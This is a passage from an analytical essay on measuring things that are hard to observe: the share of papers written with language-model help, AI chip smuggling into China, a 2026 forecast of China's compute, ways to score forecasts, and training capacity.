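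The best remedy depends on the cause. Keeping a word list secret would stop authors from reacting to it, but the list would still go out of date as developers released new models. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) instead uses words that the 2024 publications seem not to have affected, such as "crucial" and "these". It adds that authors can easily delete a suspicious word but have more trouble restoring words that a model tends to leave out. Words that models underuse may therefore remain useful markers for longer.

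#### Measuring a fading trace

Let a be the share of papers that a model helped to write, and E the factor by which those papers overuse the telltale words. Averaged over all papers, the words appear more often than normal by a factor of:

L = 1 + a·(E − 1)

An L of 1.5 means that a model helped with 20% of papers if E is 3.5, but with all of them if E has fallen to 1.5. An estimator who still used an E of 3.5 would miss this fivefold increase.

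These two values of E come from Saad and Ting (2026), *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*. They analysed 207,111 astronomy papers and let E vary by quarter. Word counts alone can't separate a from E, so they used 392 papers whose authors had declared using a language model. In their fit, E fell from 3.5 in 2023 to 1.5 by 2026, while the assisted share rose from 20% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. A rougher version of the fit gave 67% for 2025, or 56% with E held fixed.

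Saad and Ting base their estimate on papers that declare model use, which are not a random sample. They assume that authors who declare their use and authors who stay silent use the telltale words equally often. If declared authors used them twice as often as silent ones, the 2025 estimate of 54% would rise by 22 percentage points, and if they used them half as often, it would fall by four. Authors who want to hide their use have more reason to remove the words, so this assumption is more likely to make the estimate too low than too high. The estimate also depends on how often astronomers would have used the words without models, and other assumptions about that rate raise it by up to 26 points.

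Publishing a record can also lead its source to stop reporting altogether. The Chinese supercomputer owners who left the TOP500 ranking made that proxy useless without hiding any hardware, as did Nvidia when it stopped disclosing its Singapore billings.

### Do large schemes leak?

Large schemes are hard to conceal because they need brokers, drivers, warehouse staff and accountants, any of whom might talk. If each participant independently has a 2% chance of exposing the scheme in a year, a scheme with ten participants has an 82% chance of staying secret that year, and one with 100 participants has a 13% chance. This would give large schemes a much higher visible share than small ones, and could justify the minimum that the bounds require.

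Larger rewards for tips about chip smuggling would probably raise the share that is detected, so case counts would rise even if smuggling did not. Evidence from corporate fraud supports part of this argument. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in exposing them, and people were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward. The US financial regulator's whistleblower programme offers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

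A study of reported frauds includes only those that leaked. The Andersen evidence covers some that did not, and suggests that large companies, with thousands of employees, normally keep at least two thirds of their frauds hidden. Only a few people may know about a fraud, and they may all profit from it. A driver who delivers a sealed server can be part of a smuggling scheme without knowing anything worth reporting.

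Epoch AI's argument about repeat offenders is stronger because it doesn't depend on leaks at the time of each shipment. Catching a smuggler once also reveals their earlier shipments, as in the Supermicro case.

The argument applies better to past than to current smuggling. Suppose schemes of equal size start each year, operate for a year, and have a 20% chance of exposure in every year after they start. After three years, investigators would have exposed 49% of the oldest schemes, 36% of the next and 20% of the newest. In the exposed cases, a steady trade would seem to have shrunk by more than half. Epoch AI's list of cases is therefore probably less complete for 2025 than for 2024.

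Investigators also learn about past shipments only if they catch the offender at least once, and an arrest that exposes one network's history may reveal nothing about a competitor.

If the leak argument held, it could still narrow the estimates a great deal. With Epoch AI's discounts for doubtful claims set at their midpoints, the two largest cases total about 129,000 H100e and the other ten about 24,000. If at least 10% of the compute is visible in schemes of every size, the total could be as high as 1.5 million H100e. If the minimum is 50% for large schemes and 10% for the rest, the total could be no higher than about 500,000, which is below Epoch AI's central estimate. No evidence yet supports a minimum as high as 50%, and the Andersen study suggests a lower one for corporate fraud.

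## From estimates of the past to forecasts

Forecasters usually extend a trend, but the published estimates of chip smuggling include only two annual totals, for 2024 and 2025. Splitting these totals into quarters may not add any information. The latest quarters are also the least reliable, because investigators have had little time to uncover the smuggling that took place in them.

### Splitting a year into quarters

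Statistical offices have a similar problem when they know a country's output for the whole year but have only a rough indicator, such as electricity use, for each quarter. The simplest solution is to share out the annual total in proportion to the indicator:

quarterly estimate = annual total × (indicator for the quarter / indicator for the year)

Splitting each annual total in proportion to a quarterly indicator can create a false jump every January. If the totals for two years are 120 and 240 and the indicator is flat, each quarter gets 30 in the first year and 60 in the second. In 1971 the economist Frank Denton proposed choosing quarterly figures that still add up to the annual totals but keep the ratio of estimate to indicator as steady as possible. One version of his method, which minimises the sum of the squared changes in that ratio, gives 23, 26, 31 and 40 for the first year and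 50, 59, 64 and 67 for the second.

Gregory Chow and An-loh Lin published a regression method in the same year. They assume that the activity in each quarter equals β times the indicator, plus an error. Since nobody has quarterly figures for the activity, they estimate β by comparing the annual totals with the indicator's annual sums. They then predict each quarter from the indicator and spread the rest of the annual total over the four quarters, using an assumption about how similar the errors in neighbouring quarters are. With many years of data, a useless indicator can be detected because β comes out close to zero, but two annual totals for smuggling are far too few for that test.

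Epoch AI uses the proportional method for 2024, with H100 production one quarter earlier as the indicator. It reasons that more sellers enter the market as the supply of chips grows. The resulting quarterly weights, roughly 0.18, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.33, divide the annual estimate of 159,000 H100e into amounts that rise from about 29,000 in the first quarter to 52,000 in the last.

Nobody observed the rise in Epoch AI's quarterly curve. Equal weights would put 40,000 H100e in every quarter and fit the annual estimate just as well. A forecaster who extended the curve would project growth of about 22% a quarter, or more than a doubling in a year, and all of that growth would come from the H100 production figures. Using the curve as evidence that smuggling follows production would also be circular.

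Epoch AI divides 2025 into the periods before, during and after the American ban on the H20. Its model allows for larger dealers during the ban because the *Financial Times* had found one, so a bulge in its estimates for the middle of the year partly reflects where reporters were looking.

### Cases that have not surfaced yet

Smuggling cases take months or years to become public. The shipments that C4ADS described in September 2026 dated from 2023 to 2025, so the oldest had gone unreported for more than two and a half years. Counts of known cases by shipment date will therefore be low for recent quarters, even if smuggling is growing.

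Some of the delay arises between official suspicion and public charges, as in the Supermicro case. Epoch AI notes that US officials placed a hold on the company's shipments to the unnamed buyer long before prosecutors published their indictment. Until then, an outsider's list of cases omitted the largest one, even though the government already had grounds for suspicion. The charges became public in early 2026, most of a year after the alleged shipments of April and May 2025 and more than a year after the purchases of 2024.

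Epidemiologists and insurers correct for such delays by dividing the number of cases reported so far by the share that normally surfaces within the same time:

eventual reported cases = cases reported so far / share normally reported by then

Suppose investigators have so far exposed 12 schemes from 2024 and six from 2025. If 60% of schemes that ever come to light do so within two years, and 20% within one, the eventual totals are 20 for 2024 and 30 for 2025. That is an increase of 50%, although the number exposed so far fell by 50%.

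The correction is unreliable with so few cases. Even if the 20% share is exactly right, chance alone gives the estimate of 30 schemes a 90% interval of roughly 13 to 59. If the true share is 10%, the estimate doubles to 60, and if it is 40%, the estimate falls to 15 and the apparent growth becomes a decline. The usual delay must also be estimated from old cases, and it looks shorter than it is because the slowest of those are still missing. Volumes are even harder to correct, since the Supermicro indictment alone doubled the computing power on Epoch AI's list.

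The corrected figure covers only schemes that will eventually surface, so estimating the total still requires dividing by the share of schemes that ever surface. Epoch AI's detection rate already accounts for investigations that were not yet public in April 2026, so also dividing Epoch's total by a delay factor would count those cases twice. But using the same detection rate for both years would understate growth if, as seems likely, the list is less complete for 2025 than for 2024.

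### A forecast for 2026 and its parts

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate of smuggling in 2024, published a forecast before the summer of 2026 that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents of AI compute that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is an Nvidia Blackwell chip equal to about 2.5 H100e, so his forecast comes to about 800,000 H100e, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. He left out chips that Chinese companies rent, because the companies don't own them.

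| Part of the forecast | Share | H100e | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s that China imports legally | About 60% | 480,000 | American licences, Chinese import approvals and Nvidia's revenue |
| Ascend chips that Huawei makes in China | About 25% | 200,000 | Supplies of high-bandwidth memory |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends that proxies have made abroad | About 15% | 120,000 | Court cases, dealers' sales and customs gaps |

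#### Licences without deliveries

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, though James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. An analyst who used licences as a proxy for imports could have expected China to import up to a million chips.

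Far fewer H200 chips arrived in China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries in mid-July as negligible. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each by 19 August. In November, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, reported that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia's interim chief executive then said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

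If "several" means five companies and each got 10,000 H200s, 50,000 had reached the mainland. If all ten licensed companies got 10,000, the total was 100,000. This range is 10 to 21% of the H200 portion of the forecast.

Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on the reported size of the Hong Kong stockpile. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would buy 85,000 to 96,000 chips at the prices of $25,000 to $28,200 used earlier. The $2.4 billion covers all Hopper products, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out, and a sale doesn't mean that a chip entered the mainland. At the same prices, the stockpile would be worth $15 billion to $17 billion. Nvidia cannot have recorded most of it as sales in that quarter, so either the company still owned many of the chips, it had booked the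 sales at another time, or Reuters' sources overstated the number.

Nvidia's own guidance was no better a predictor. In August Nvidia assumed it would earn no data centre compute revenue from China in the quarter that brought in the $2.4 billion. This was a cautious assumption for investors, and a forecaster who read it as a prediction of zero would have been wrong.

#### The border decides the result

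If the other two parts of the forecast are exactly right, they add up to 320,000 H100e. Adding the H200s known to be in the mainland gives a total of 370,000 to 420,000 H100e, or 148,000 to 168,000 B300-equivalents, which is at the bottom of Grunewald's interval. Including the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong as well raises the total to about 400,000 B300-equivalents, which is well inside the interval and above his central figure.

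Counting chips in Hong Kong as part of China's stock is defensible, and so is excluding them. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, explicitly included Hong Kong and Macau in China. But a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse adds nothing to the compute Chinese developers can use until Beijing releases it. Chips that Chinese companies own but must keep outside the mainland are another borderline case.

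Grunewald's three categories leave out other hardware that could matter. CNA also relays a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. If each card had only the H20's 0.15 H100e, the order would add 450,000 H100e, about as much as the H200 shortfall. The report counts orders rather than deliveries, however, and the cards may arrive after 2026.

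#### The parts that depend on proxies

Grunewald expected a shortage of memory, not processors, to limit how many chips Huawei could make. Each finished chip needs both, so the number Huawei can assemble is either the number of processors available or the available memory divided by the memory each chip needs, whichever is smaller. Counting only processors would make the forecast too high, and an unreported stock of memory would make it too low.

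Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. This is a loose upper limit, since 4% would be 300,000 H100e even if Nvidia made only 7.5 million H100e, the equivalent of the 3 million Blackwells it had shipped by October 2025. Huawei's Horinger campus alone grew by 62,000 H100e between March and August, almost a third of what Grunewald expected from Huawei in the whole year. Some of those chips may date from 2025, but his forecast looks more likely to be too low than too high.

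If smuggled chips make up two thirds of the last part of the forecast, they come to a tenth of the total, or 80,000 H100e. That is a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 and about a quarter of ChinaTalk's. Chinese companies could not legally buy the nearly half a million H200s that would have made such a steep fall plausible. By the end of October, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

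High prices encourage smuggling, but they may also mean that fewer chips are getting through, so we can't infer the smuggled volume from them. They do suggest that smuggling makes up some of the difference when legal imports fall short, which probably makes the total easier to forecast than its parts. Cases from 2026 will take years to surface, so seeing few indictments by December would be poor evidence that smuggling fell.

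### The judgement of 2023

Known volumes of smuggled chips were tiny when CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimated that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year. It forecast growth for three reasons: AI would become a higher priority for the Chinese state and industry, legal chips would fall further behind because the performance limit was fixed, and there would be many more controlled chips to divert.

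The forecast was right about the direction but much too low. Grunewald and Aird estimated that smugglers linked to the Chinese state could obtain 5,500 chips in 2025 if they attempted large-scale smuggling and governments took no new countermeasures, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about 50 times as many. If Grunewald and Aird's distribution was lognormal, it implied less than a 2% chance of a total that high.

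In one of their scenarios, cloud companies in third countries bought chips in bulk and sent most of them on to China, much as prosecutors and reporters later alleged. They estimated 14,000 chips for that scenario but settled on a lower overall figure, partly because they thought large-scale smuggling was harder than it looks from afar. The lower figure was further from the later estimates.

The comparison is less decisive than the factor of 50 suggests, because Epoch AI's figure is also an estimate. Its 90% interval for 2025 starts at 110,000 chips, and its distribution implies a somewhat more than 25% chance that the true number was below 200,000, which would put it within the 2023 interval. The 2023 starting level is even harder to check because the later estimates begin with 2024.

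### Settling a forecast nobody can verify

A forecaster can predict the true quantity or the published estimate of it, and the two can differ a lot. A forecaster who thinks investigators find only 12.5% of smuggling, half of Epoch AI's median rate, should expect the true amount to be about twice what a diversion model like Epoch AI's gives. The published estimate may also be easier to predict, because estimators reuse one another's inputs, so the next estimate may resemble the last one even if smuggling has changed.

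Only a forecast of the published number can be reliably settled, and it has to name the series, version, unit and territory. Epoch AI made two substantive changes to its database of chip owners in April 2026, first correcting the mistake over Oracle's chips and then adding smuggled chips. Together the changes would have raised China's share of compute from the first published figure of just over 5% to about 9%. A bet on "China's share at the end of 2025" could therefore have had different winners depending on whether it was settled at the beginning or end of that month.

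The series on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page also change, with updates to chip imports on 12 November 2026 and chip sales on 24 November. A workable question would be how many H100e the import database will show for mainland China, excluding Hong Kong, in 2026, using the first version published after 1 July 2027. The forecaster should state in advance how the question will be resolved if the series ends or its method changes, and should save a copy of the version used.

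Once the outcome is known, a common rule scores an interval by adding its width to a penalty for missing. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end, and a lower score is better. Grunewald's interval is 450,000 B300-equivalents wide, so it would score 490,000 if the outcome were 148,000 and 450,000 if it were 400,000. A rival interval of 250,000 to 400,000 would score 2.19 million in the first case and 150,000 in the second, so which forecast was better would depend on whether Hong Kong counts. No single result can show whether someone's 90% intervals are reliable, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one time in ten.

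Conditional forecasts also need a rule for deciding whether the condition was met. If the smugglers of 2025 were mostly independent dealers, one could argue that Grunewald and Aird's condition was never met and treat their forecast as void, even though far more chips probably reached China than they expected.

Settling a forecast of the truth would require an audit. CNAS proposed in 2023 that the US government register exported chips and inspect a random sample. If N of S registered chips have been smuggled, the number of inspections that gives a probability p of finding at least one is:

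n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of a million registered chips had been smuggled, 229 inspections would give a 90% chance of finding at least one smuggled chip. This could settle whether large-scale smuggling had occurred, but estimating the total precisely would require many more inspections. Inspections would also miss chips that never entered the register.

### From chips to training runs

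Grunewald estimates that his 320,000 B300-equivalents could train about six models on the scale of xAI's Grok 4 at once. That implies about 53,000 B300-equivalents, or 133,000 H100e, per model. His 90% interval corresponds to roughly three to 11 models.

A forecast of China's total training capacity also has to include the chips China already had. Epoch AI's figures imply a stock of about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 million that is due entirely to uncertainty about smuggling. Adding Grunewald's original forecast, and ignoring chips that fail, gives about 2.7 million at the end of 2026. If the errors in the stock and the forecast are independent, the range is roughly 2.1 to 3.8 million. Even if the forecast of chips added in 2026 were exactly right, the range would still be 2.3 to 3.6 million, because the number of chips smuggled by the end of 2025 is uncertain.

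If every chip were used for training, that stock could support about 20 models of Grok 4's size, with a range of 16 to 29. But ChinaTalk estimates that training accounts for a little under a quarter of the computing that Chinese companies need. If we assume a share of 20%, with a range of 10 to 40%, the central estimate falls to four models, with a range of about two to nine. Knowing the stock exactly would narrow that range only to two to eight, so better smuggling estimates would help much less than better data on how companies use their chips.

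Dividing a national stock by the size of one training run also assumes that the chips are interchangeable and in the same place. The Information reported in July that Beijing would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors to run finished models. A shortage of H200s could therefore hurt training more than the national total suggests. The 50,000 to 100,000 H200s that had probably reached the mainland by November were too few for one model of Grok 4's size on this measure, and they belonged to several competing companies.
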